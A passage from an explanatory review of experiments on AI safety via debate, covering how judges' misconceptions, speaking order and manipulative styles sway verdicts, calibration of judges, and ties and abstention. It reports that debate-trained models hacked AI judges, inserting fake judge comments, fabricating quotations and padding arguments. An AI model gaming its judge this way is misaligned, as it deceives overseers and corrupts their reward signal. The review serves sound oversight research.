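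Balancing the judges' beliefs also hides what would happen if most people shared a misconception. In the three combined groups, judges with a false general belief were right 44% of the time after the debate, and those with a correct one were right 70% of the time. If four out of five judges held the false belief, overall accuracy would be about 49% at the same rates. Training on those verdicts would reward the dishonest debater slightly more often than the honest one.

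### Whether a correction carries over to related questions

A judge who changes one answer may have learned something about the topic or may only have accepted one debater's conclusion. To find out which, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. After the debate about US policy on supersonic flight, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who now accepts that supersonic airliners existed should be more likely to choose the commercial flight.

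These judges were right 50.56% of the time on the first question, before the debate, and 58.43% of the time on the second, after it. The second figure was not significantly above chance (confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues note that this is almost the same as the 57.6% reached by judges who answered the question they had seen debated, and they take the similarity as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to the second question.

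That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The difference between the two groups could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. If nothing had carried over and these judges had been guessing, the gap would have been about 8 points, which is well within that range. The second question was also different from the first, so part of the change could have occurred because one was easier. A group that answered the second question without reading a debate would have provided a proper baseline.

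Most of the apparent improvement came from judges with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 31% to 48%, while accuracy among those with a correct one went from 73% to 71%. This is what we would expect if the debates corrected general beliefs, but each group had fewer than 50 people, so the result is only suggestive.

### What people knew already

Judges can also appear to oversee an AI system well when they are only using what they already know. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues argue this in *Confirmation bias*, which reanalyses an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. They suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

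Recchia and colleagues think some of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the others. Alone, they would average 55%. If the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, the two together would average 76%. That is better than either alone, without the person evaluating any of the model's arguments. On questions too hard for the person to answer at all, the pair would do only as well as the model.

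The transcripts fit this explanation. On the questions that tested factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. If cross-examination had produced the gains, longer conversations should have helped. However, people presumably talk longer about harder questions, which could hide a real benefit. On questions about long stories, where people couldn't have known the answers beforehand, conversation length made no difference.

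Asking judges for an answer before the debate doesn't remove the influence of prior knowledge, because the debate may help by reminding them of something they already know about, such as Concorde. This benefit would disappear on questions where no person knows anything relevant.

#### Arguments for one answer or both

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments on questions about law, surgery and Lojban. In the first, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 before choosing between two answers, and half of them also read an argument it had written for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who did not read the arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the model, while those who did scored 73%, not significantly different from it. Reading both arguments may have reduced the accuracy people lost by overruling the model, but they could have done at least as well by always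 accepting its answer.

In the second experiment, 106 people read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions rather than arguments for both sides. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and they spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

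On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. When they found no evidence against it, many took that as support for it. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

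A capable opponent might have supplied the evidence that these people couldn't find. Neither experiment tested this, since even the first had only one argument for each answer and no rebuttal. The results are therefore weak evidence about full debates, but they do suggest a more demanding comparison, with judges who are helped by a frontier model that chooses its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with such a model.

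The experiments on COVID-19 and little-known science don't fill this gap, because their consultants defended the wrong answer about half the time. Carro and colleagues found that the larger AI models they tested were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, while people were right less than 60% of the time after reading one. People would have done much better by asking one of these models and believing its answer. This doesn't refute debate, which is meant for situations where nobody can safely do that. But debate could still make people's decisions worse if it leads them to overrule a mostly reliable model.

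### AI judges with false beliefs

AI judges are cheaper to test than people, but giving one a false belief is difficult. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to adopt the false general belief about each topic. After the debates, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among people who actually held the false belief, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. People aren't necessarily more open to correction, because all three models did well without the instruction and so probably knew most of the answers. The instruction also told them to respond from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and a model that stayed wrong may have just given more weight to the first part. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o did better than people when it was given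 profiles of the human judges, including their views on COVID-19. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters could see the profile and 77.3% when they couldn't, compared with 70.1% for people. The profiles apparently left much of the model's own knowledge intact. An AI judge with an assigned belief can therefore do much worse or somewhat better than the people it is meant to imitate, which makes it a poor guide to how they would respond to a debate.

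## What tips an even choice, and whether trained debaters learn to use it

When the true side has only a small lead, factors unrelated to the truth can decide many verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University measured the effect of such factors. They had AI debaters argue about who committed the crime in short detective stories. They then rewrote one side's case in a manipulative style and counted how many more people voted for it.

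### Four mysteries and 68 debates

The four stories came from a website where readers try to solve short mysteries, and were about a missing quarterback, a stolen diamond necklace, a stolen briefcase and a stolen school trophy. Each has a published solution, so the researchers knew who was guilty. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. To make the false accusation plausible, Liu and colleagues picked the innocent suspect whom the website's readers found most suspicious, measured by "guilty" votes minus "innocent" votes.

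This produced a close vote in some stories but not others. In the necklace story, 1,040 readers voted the culprit guilty and 913 voted the innocent rival guilty. In the quarterback story, the figures were 1,463 and 289.

The judges read only the debate, not the story. Each side first set out some facts, then accused its suspect, then answered the other side's accusation, which made six turns in all. The debaters had instructions to interpret the evidence as they liked but not to invent any. For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 altered ones, using four manipulations on either the true or the false side, in two versions each:

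- **Anchoring:** the debater organised its later arguments around the facts it had stated at the start.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relied on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation.
- **Jargon:** the debater used legal or forensic-sounding terms that added nothing to the argument.
- **Length:** the debater used more words and detail than the argument needed.

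The length manipulation also gave the debater an extra supporting reason, so it wasn't purely a matter of style.

The experiment changed only the manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal, and kept the opponent's turns word for word from the plain debate. This isolates the effect of the tactics, but it also means the opponent never responded to them. An honest debater could have translated the jargon or pointed out the fallacy, and debate relies on such replies. The experiment therefore measures how far these tactics move judges when nobody objects to them.

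Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online. Each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit's accuser. The researchers excluded two people who failed a question about the story and 29 who read implausibly fast, which left 369.

### How far verdicts moved

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the manipulation was on that speaker's side and 49.7% of the time when it was on the second speaker's side. Liu and colleagues report half of this 17-point difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Every story had the manipulation on each side equally often, so differences between the stories can't easily explain the result.

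The estimated effect of each manipulation was 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, since only about 75 people saw each. There was no evidence that any one worked better than the others (p = .956). The experiment shows that the tactics as a set shift verdicts, but not which ones are responsible.

In the plain debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, more often than when the first speaker's case was manipulated. If manipulation simply makes a case more attractive, that figure should have been the lower of the two. Only 72 people judged a plain debate, so this could easily be chance, but it means the evidence about manipulation comes from comparing the two manipulated conditions with each other, not with plain debates.

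Before showing the altered debates to people, the researchers tested each one on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge changed its verdict in favour of the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore reflect jargon and padding that had already worked on an AI judge, so the figure overestimates the effect in everyday writing. This is less of a problem for predicting what a trained debater would do, because training also keeps whatever works.

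The AI judges moved much further than the people did. In their published verdicts, they identified the culprit 78% of the time when the manipulation was on the true side and 28% of the time when it was on the false side. Measured the same way as the human result, that is a shift of about 25 points, roughly three times as large. Some of the difference must come from the filter, which selected debates using these verdicts. Still, tactics that had worked on AI judges also worked on people, to a lesser extent, so a debater that learns to fool an AI judge during training may learn tactics that fool people too.

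The debates were very even on average. Judges identified the culprit 51.5% of the time overall and 51.4% in the plain debates, so the manipulation didn't make accurate judges inaccurate. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped. Accuracy varied widely between stories. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts in English, it was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase.

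### The advantage of speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker 59% of the time even when that speaker argued the false side. A preference for the first speaker is a simpler explanation for these results than people recognising the truth more easily when they hear it first.

| | First speaker was right | First speaker was wrong |
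|---|---|---|
| Judges chose the first speaker, all debates | 63% | 59% |
| Judges chose the first speaker, plain debates only | 75% | 68% |

Judges preferred the first speaker almost as strongly when that speaker was accusing an innocent person as when accusing the guilty one. In the model of the choice, the effect of speaking first was about 0.27, the effect of the manipulation was about 0.22, and the true side's lead was about 0.05, all in units of the noise in the judge's comparison.

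Most research on conflicting evidence would have predicted an advantage for the last speaker instead, but that advantage is less likely when judges give a single verdict at the end, as they did here. The first speaker also introduced the case to judges who knew nothing about it, and may have shaped how they understood the rest.

However, the difference might have nothing to do with speaking order, because the researchers kept the same order in every version of a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the briefcase and trophy stories. If the true case happened to be harder to make in the last two, judges would have been less accurate there whoever spoke first. Liu and colleagues regard the order as balanced, since each arrangement applied to two stories, but four stories are too few for differences in difficulty to average out. The very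 small p-value (below .001) reflects the number of judges, not the number of stories.

The order seems likely to have mattered, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The two pairs of stories were about equally difficult for website readers, who had read the full stories. Of the "guilty" votes they cast for the two suspects, the culprit received 84% in the quarterback story and 53% in the necklace story (the first pair), and 58% in the briefcase story and 86% in the trophy story (the second pair). The six AI judges were also right more often about the plain debates in the second pair (8 of 12 verdicts) than in the first (5 of 12). Neither comparison is conclusive, because the debates left out parts of the stories and AI judges can themselves favor one speaking position.

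The obvious remedy is to run every debate in both orders. In an experiment, this would separate the effect of order from that of the story. In training, different judges could read the two versions and the developer could average their verdicts, so that each debater benefits once from going first. This wouldn't make the judges better at finding the truth, though, since 63% and 41% average to 52%.

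Swapping also requires turns that make sense in either order. Carro and colleagues could do it because their debaters wrote each turn without seeing the other's. Swapping is impossible when one debater criticises a solution the other has already written, as in most of the recent training experiments.

### What judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of those who had seen a manipulated debate, 55% reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who had seen a plain one, so most of these reports probably had little to do with the manipulation. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified both the side and the type of manipulation. Judges recognised length manipulation most often, at 21%, compared with about 8% for each of the other types.

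The 88 people who identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = .014). Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing a manipulation may lead people to discount the argument. But people answered the questions after giving their verdict, and having just rejected a case may also make someone more inclined to call it biased.

Noticing the manipulation didn't make people more accurate, either. Those who identified the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. This is expected, because the manipulation was on the true side in half of the debates. A judge who distrusts anyone using jargon will sometimes reject an honest debater. Judges who spot a trick have good reason to ignore it, but it is evidence against the conclusion only if dishonest debaters use such tricks more often than honest ones.

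Knowing about these tactics in advance didn't help either. People who said they were familiar with the manipulation in their debate voted for the manipulated side as often as people who weren't. Familiarity with detective stories didn't help people find the culprit, and those who claimed to know the genre well were right less often than those who claimed little familiarity (42% against 58%). That difference was barely significant, and it was one of many the researchers tested.

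Judges who explained their verdicts mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Most of this difference comes from the necklace story, in which the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet, while her innocent rival wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Among judges who explained a verdict on this story, 29 of the 34 who cited physical evidence were right, but only 4 of the 16 who cited something else. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

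Even these judges voted for the manipulated side 69% of the time, no less often than people who gave other reasons. One judge of the necklace debate chose the rival, calling the argument against him more persuasive because his pockets seemed to offer a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet. The debater who made that argument had been using the length manipulation, but the judge apparently didn't notice that the argument's length might have affected the choice.

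### What a small bias does to the reward

Suppose that in training a debater receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the honest debater wins with probability p, its average reward is:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Carro and colleagues' judges were 57.6% accurate after a debate. At that accuracy, the honest debater receives an average reward of +0.15 per debate and the dishonest debater receives −0.15. If the dishonest debater then uses a presentation cue that lowers accuracy by 8.6 points, to 49.0%, the honest debater's average reward falls to −0.02, and training would slightly favor the dishonest debater.

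This calculation is an illustration, since it combines two studies with different judges and questions. Across Liu and colleagues' confidence interval, the reward for honesty would range from +0.09 to −0.13. The result also depends on the debates being close. When judges are right 88% of the time, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model of the choice predicts that a cue of the same strength lowers their accuracy to about 83%, which still leaves a reward for honesty of +0.66.

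The calculation also assumes that only the dishonest debater uses the cue. In most proposals, both debaters are copies of the same model, so anything one learns is available to the other. If the cue adds 8.6 points to either side and cancels out when both use it, the honest debater's average reward is:

| | Dishonest debater argues plainly | Dishonest debater uses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater argues plainly | +0.15 | −0.02 |
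| Honest debater uses the cue | +0.32 | +0.15 |

Each debater does better by using the cue, whatever the other does, so training should teach both to use it. Once they do, honesty again earns +0.15. On this view, debates would fill with jargon and padding, but telling the truth would still be the better strategy.

The effects may not cancel when both debaters use these tactics. Some tactics may help a false case more, for instance because a fallacy can fill a gap in an argument and a true argument may have fewer gaps. If a developer also trains the model not to mislead people, the honest debater may stop using the cue while the dishonest one continues. And if both sides surround their evidence with extra words, the judge may find it harder to see which case is better, so the reward for honesty would be less than +0.15. Liu and colleagues never manipulated both sides of the same debate, so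 their results don't show whether the effects would cancel.

#### Random and systematic errors

Judges can make many mistakes without teaching a debater to lie, as long as the mistakes are random. Suppose a judge who would be right 57.6% of the time decides half of the verdicts by coin toss. Accuracy falls to 53.8%, and the average reward for honesty falls from about +0.15 to +0.08. The reward still favours honesty, but the signal is weaker, so training needs more data. The developer would need about 690 verdicts instead of 170 for the average reward to be two standard errors above zero.

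A systematic error is one that judges make in the same direction each time, so more data doesn't correct it. If a cue makes the dishonest debater win more often, training on more verdicts will more reliably teach debaters to argue dishonestly.

A developer can sometimes turn a systematic error into a random one. If a coin toss decides who speaks first, judges' preference for the first speaker helps each side equally often. But debaters choose their own wording, so a coin toss can't balance out jargon's effect on judges.

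Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting judges' systematic errors instead of by being right. A debater can do it without intending to or understanding how the judge thinks. If a debater happens to use a cue in half of its debates and wins those debates 8.6 percentage points more often, the difference would be clear after about 540 verdicts, by the same standard of two standard errors. Training that reinforces whatever precedes a win could then make using the cue a habit.

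### Debaters trained against AI judges

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained models to debate, but the verdicts did not become significantly more accurate. The following year, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success. The models debated copies of themselves about stories and had to defend the false answer half the time. As they got better at winning, the AI judge became more accurate. If they had mainly been learning tricks, accuracy should have stayed the same or fallen.

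The clearest evidence on judge hacking comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker, fixed AI judge voted on each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to monitor training.

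Without an opponent, the model soon learned to hack the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Among other things, it inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the AI judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

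In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution and received whatever share of the votes the solver didn't. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed close to its peak instead of falling. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because on a task with no known answers, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

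#### What the critic learned

The critic found real gaps in the solutions, but it also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It ended up behaving the same way whether it was told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, or to make the strongest possible case against every solution, because the reward was the same.

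With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic began making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own.

All this happened with each critique limited to between 50 and 150 words. Without that limit, the critic won almost every debate, because the AI judge favoured longer text. Length also had the largest estimated effect on people in the detective debates, though that estimate was very uncertain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters.

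The solver improved even while its critic was learning to mislead the judge. A critic that attacks every solution makes both correct and incorrect solutions win less often, but as long as correct ones still win more often than incorrect ones, the solver does best by getting the answer right. In their summary of the work, the researchers compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer.

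Two further tests support this. When the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. When they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's accuracy still improved about as much as before. This is reassuring about this design, where the judge assesses one solution, but less so about debates between a true and a false answer, where tricking the judge directly rewards the false answer.

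Training a debater to convince a judge of the truth seems harder than training it to mislead. In another experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to tell good solutions from bad ones, but made only slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the AI judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. This suggests that a debater can identify the right answer and still fail to learn how to convince a judge of it.

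Changing the form of the verdict didn't help. The model hacked the AI judge even faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions than when it assessed one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Preliminary debates that allowed a draw did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

#### Other experiments with AI judges

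Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar design but got a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but judge hacking increased during training as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They point out that the model had nearly mastered the problems before training began, and think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how much reasoning it could do. Both teams found that critics learn to deceive AI judges, but they used different models and problems, so it's hard to say why hacking decreased in one experiment and increased in the other.

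Even a little optimisation against a judge can make answers more convincing but less accurate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by having a model write many solutions and picking those an AI judge liked best. On a small set of programming questions, picking the best of up to 20 solutions had this effect, and adding a critic removed it. But on visual logic puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Making the critic more persuasive had no clear benefit in any of the tests, which covered only 28 questions. The method also can't reveal tricks that a model would learn gradually over many questions.

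*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* addresses the narrower question of whether a critic helps an AI judge assign the right reward. The researchers trained no debaters. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems where the judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. Adding a critic helped in three of the pairs, mostly because the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when only the solver argued its case. This is useful because rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to produce more of them.

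In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a program that gave the wrong result when its input was zero. The critic pointed this out, but the judge wrongly stated in its table of checks that the program had a special rule for zero, and confidently accepted the program. In that pair of models, the judge had done some real checking for 82% of its correct verdicts when only the solver argued, but for only 31% when there was also a critic.

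In the successful cases, the judge usually had something small and specific to check. One program was supposed to build a tree (a branching diagram) whose parts added up to a given total, but it accepted impossible totals. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic supplied a short input that the program should have rejected, the judge worked through it and changed its verdict. Elasky and colleagues warn that a model trained on more accurate verdicts of this kind wouldn't necessarily improve or remain robust.

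### Whether anyone has trained debaters on human verdicts

All these studies used AI judges for training. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on human verdicts. Khan and colleagues came closest to optimising debaters for human judges, but they selected arguments that a language model rated as persuasive. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use and did not test whether debaters would discover them.

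One reason to use AI judges is that people can't assess long outputs quickly enough to guide reinforcement learning. A single attempt at a long task can produce millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). According to Google DeepMind, developers expect one generation of AI systems to judge the next, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results.

We therefore have to infer what training on human verdicts would do. People probably wouldn't fall for a solution that pretends to quote its own judge, at least not for long. The detective debates did sway people, though much less than they swayed the AI judges, and most people couldn't identify which side had swayed them. Kenton and colleagues also cite work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showing that ordinary RLHF, which has no opposing debater, can encourage answers that are convincing but wrong.

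An opponent might prevent some of this by pointing out the flaws. In the mathematics experiments, the solver with a critic stopped using the crude tricks that the solver without one had learned, but the critic learned tricks of its own. A person judging such a debate would see a more reliable answer, but also a critic that had learned to attack it whether or not it was right. The critic would do more damage if the person accepted its objections without checking them.

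## Whether judges know when they cannot tell

A judge who can't tell which of two arguments is right does the least harm by saying so. The developer can then discard the verdict, extend the debate or ask someone else. This only works if judges notice when they can't tell.

Researchers measure this with calibration and selective accuracy. A judge is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are correct. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the verdicts that remain after dropping the less confident ones. A judge who is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that judge's confidence to pick out the better verdicts. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael treats calibration as a goal of debate in its own right, because a judge with a realistic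 sense of their uncertainty can avoid serious mistakes.

### Confidence in close debates

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice when the two sides of a debate are equally plausible. The detective debates come closest, since judges identified the culprit only about half the time. Judges who knew how little they could tell should have reported low confidence. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports in an appendix that judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and that accuracy hardly varied with confidence.

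Judges who voted for the manipulated side tended to be more confident. The odds that a judge had voted for that side were 19% higher for each extra point of confidence (p = .048), or about 70% higher at the top of the scale than in the middle. The result is barely significant and comes from one of many tests, but it fits the model of the choice, in which a presentation cue can make one of two equally plausible arguments seem clearly better. If the association is real, keeping only the most confident verdicts would have favoured the manipulated side more strongly without improving accuracy.

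Judges can also be slow to notice that they aren't learning anything from a debate. Michael and colleagues measured how much judges learned per round in bits, where moving from 50% to certainty in the true answer counts as one bit. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round in debates between people, but no more than 0.01 in AI debates and in both kinds of consultancy. They still continued for about four rounds on average in those three conditions, despite the penalty for each extra round. These averages include rounds that moved judges away from the true answer as well as toward it, so many judges may have felt that they were making progress.

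More encouragingly, judges in the same experiment's AI debates frequently gave probabilities between 50% and 60%, and they were better calibrated in that range than elsewhere. GPT-4 quoted little and often repeated itself in these debates, and at least some judges seem to have realised that they had little evidence to judge by.

### Confidence when the true side is ahead

Judges' confidence predicts accuracy better when the true side has the better case. Carro and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after the debate, and pooled the main debate group with the people who later discussed their debate in groups. Accuracy was 61.3% over all verdicts, 74.0% at a confidence of 75 or more, and 75.0% at 85 or more. Only 27.6% of verdicts, roughly 60, had a confidence of 85 or more, so the 75.0% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Verdicts below 85 were right about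 56% of the time.

These figures don't show that judges can tell a close debate from a lopsided one. Suppose every debate in the model were equally close, with the true side leading by just enough to give 61.3% accuracy. If judges kept only the 27.6% of verdicts in which one side seemed furthest ahead, 72% of those would be right, almost the same as the real result. Confident verdicts are more accurate in the model only because it takes a larger error to make the false side seem far ahead than slightly ahead.

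Michael and colleagues' judges gave probabilities, which makes overconfidence easier to detect. In debates between people, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, whereas calibrated judges would have been right at least 95% of the time. Across all verdicts in these debates, 84% were right. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. The researchers also grouped final verdicts into ten-point confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 11 points in human debates, 16 in AI debates and 17 in both human and AI consultancies.

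Overconfidence matters most when a debate reaches a stalemate. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that on some questions both debaters' best arguments may be too complex for the judge to follow. They hope the judge will then report uncertainty instead of confidently believing the wrong answer. The mistakes judges made while nearly certain suggest that they can't yet be relied on to do this.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancies, considerably worse. But a judge who was right as often as the debate judges and always said 70% would have scored 0.21, so varying their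 confidence made the debate judges' score worse overall. Judges were overconfident in both formats, especially above 80%.

The comparison is rough because some judges evidently did not use the confidence scale as a probability. They gave ratings below 40 to the answer they had chosen out of two.

Consultancy, where no opponent challenges a consultant who supports a false belief, also made some judges more confident in their mistakes. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

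Judges who start out unsure don't seem to do worse. In the COVID-19 debates, people with low initial confidence were right 76.7% of the time afterwards, compared with 66.7% for moderate confidence and 70.7% for high confidence. The percentages imply only about 30 debates in the low-confidence group, so the difference could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained about 4 points more from debate, but this wasn't significant either. Neither result supports excluding people who say at the start that they're unsure.

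### Confidence that research did not justify

Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, which involved no debates, is the clearest example of confidence rising without good reason. Online research made people more confident, on average, even in GPT-4's wrong answers, though it raised their confidence more in the right ones.

Compared with receiving no suggestions, receiving GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up reduced how much confidence people gained in right answers, but not how much they gained in wrong ones.

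At least one participant knew that they couldn't tell which answer was right. They wrote that their research on a legal question hadn't brought them close to an answer, so "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Relying on GPT-4 was sensible because it was usually right, but this answer was wrong, and the participant had become more confident in it. A debate judge can't rely on the AI system's record in this way, because both debaters are normally copies of the same model.

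### Ties, abstention and referral

Irving and Askell allow ties and expect them to be common between strong debaters, who would lose by disagreeing with a true statement. When debaters tie because they agree, the tie is good evidence for their answer. A developer would need to record these ties separately from those where the debaters give opposing answers and the judge can't choose between them. Experiments that assign one debater a false answer allow only the second kind.

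Irving and Askell think inaction is usually a safe fallback when a question remains open. An AI system could delay a potentially catastrophic decision while people gather more data, choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or return the question to people to deliberate further. Doing nothing may not be the best choice, but it leaves the world roughly as it would be without a powerful AI system. They acknowledge exceptions, such as a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately swerve left or right.

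When a judge cannot tell which side is right, the system can take no action, but in training the developer still has to decide what reward to give. If a win earns +1 and a loss −1, forcing the judge to guess gives each debater an average reward of 0. Scoring a tie as 0 gives the same average with less noise. But treating every hesitant verdict as a tie would discard useful information, since Carro and colleagues' judges were right about 56% of the time when their confidence was below 85.

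Even so, discarding doubtful verdicts could make training more efficient. The honest debater's average reward is +0.23 if every verdict counts (61.3% accuracy) and +0.50 if only the most confident 27.6% count (75.0% accuracy). For the average to be two standard errors above zero, people would need to judge about 75 debates in the first case and about 45 in the second. This estimate is based on about 60 confident verdicts, so the real saving could be much smaller or nonexistent.

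The more serious drawback is that abstention removes the training signal from the questions people find hardest to judge, which are the ones debate is meant for. The developer would have to hope that a model rewarded for honesty on clearer questions would also be honest on the harder ones.

People may also abstain too rarely. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment, the payments favoured abstaining when judges were less than 60% sure. Judges abstained on only about 8% of questions without the arguments and 7% with them. But they were right about 80% of the time when they did answer, so they may often have been sure enough to answer.

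Another objection to allowing ties is that a losing debater gains by confusing the judge. If judges are right 88% of the time, the dishonest debater averages −0.76, and could raise this to 0 by making every debate end in a tie. Forced choice has the same weakness, since a completely confused judge guesses, which also gives an average of 0. But ties make the tactic easier. Suppose judges declare a tie whenever they are less than 75% sure. A dishonest debater then only has to reduce the judge's confidence in the true answer from 90% to 70% to get a tie, whereas a judge forced to choose would still pick the honest side. Barnes and Christiano point out that debaters can use obfuscated arguments to confuse judges even in free-form debates.

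Penalising both debaters for a tie would remove this incentive only if the dishonest debater's penalty were as large as for losing. It would also punish an honest debater when the evidence is balanced. The 2018 proposal to reward a debater who successfully defends an admission of ignorance would at least treat that case fairly. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from allowing draws in preliminary runs with an AI judge.

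Referral leaves the question open and sends doubtful verdicts to another round, a second judge or an expert. At Carro and colleagues' rates, a developer who referred every verdict with confidence below 85 would accept 276 out of 1,000 verdicts and send 724 for review. About 69 of the accepted verdicts would be wrong, compared with 387 if the developer accepted them all. A debater would gain nothing by confusing the judge if the reviewer could resolve the confusion. But none of the 69 confident mistakes would reach a reviewer unless the developer also checked a random sample of confident verdicts. A reviewer also cannot settle the coin flip without a fact that the original judge lacked.

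### Reporting a probability

A judge can give the probability that each answer is right instead of naming a winner. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge is split 51% to 49%, the debaters score −0.97 and −1.03, almost a tie, whereas a forced choice would give one side a full win.

This makes close verdicts less arbitrary, but it gives a losing debater a strong reason to confuse the judge. A dishonest debater whose answer the judge considers 5% likely scores −4.3. If the debater can raise that to 50%, without convincing the judge that the answer is true, the score rises 3.3 points to −1, while the honest debater loses only 0.9.

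A similar score can discourage judges from overstating their confidence. Someone who is right 88% of the time averages −0.81 if they always say 99%, but −0.53 if they always say 88%. Michael and colleagues' software showed judges what they would score if either answer turned out to be right, and told them the correct answer after each debate. Judges' pay didn't depend on the score, but they competed on a leaderboard. This feedback and incentive weren't enough to stop them from being overconfident at the top of the scale.

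#### When 99.99% beats an honest 98%

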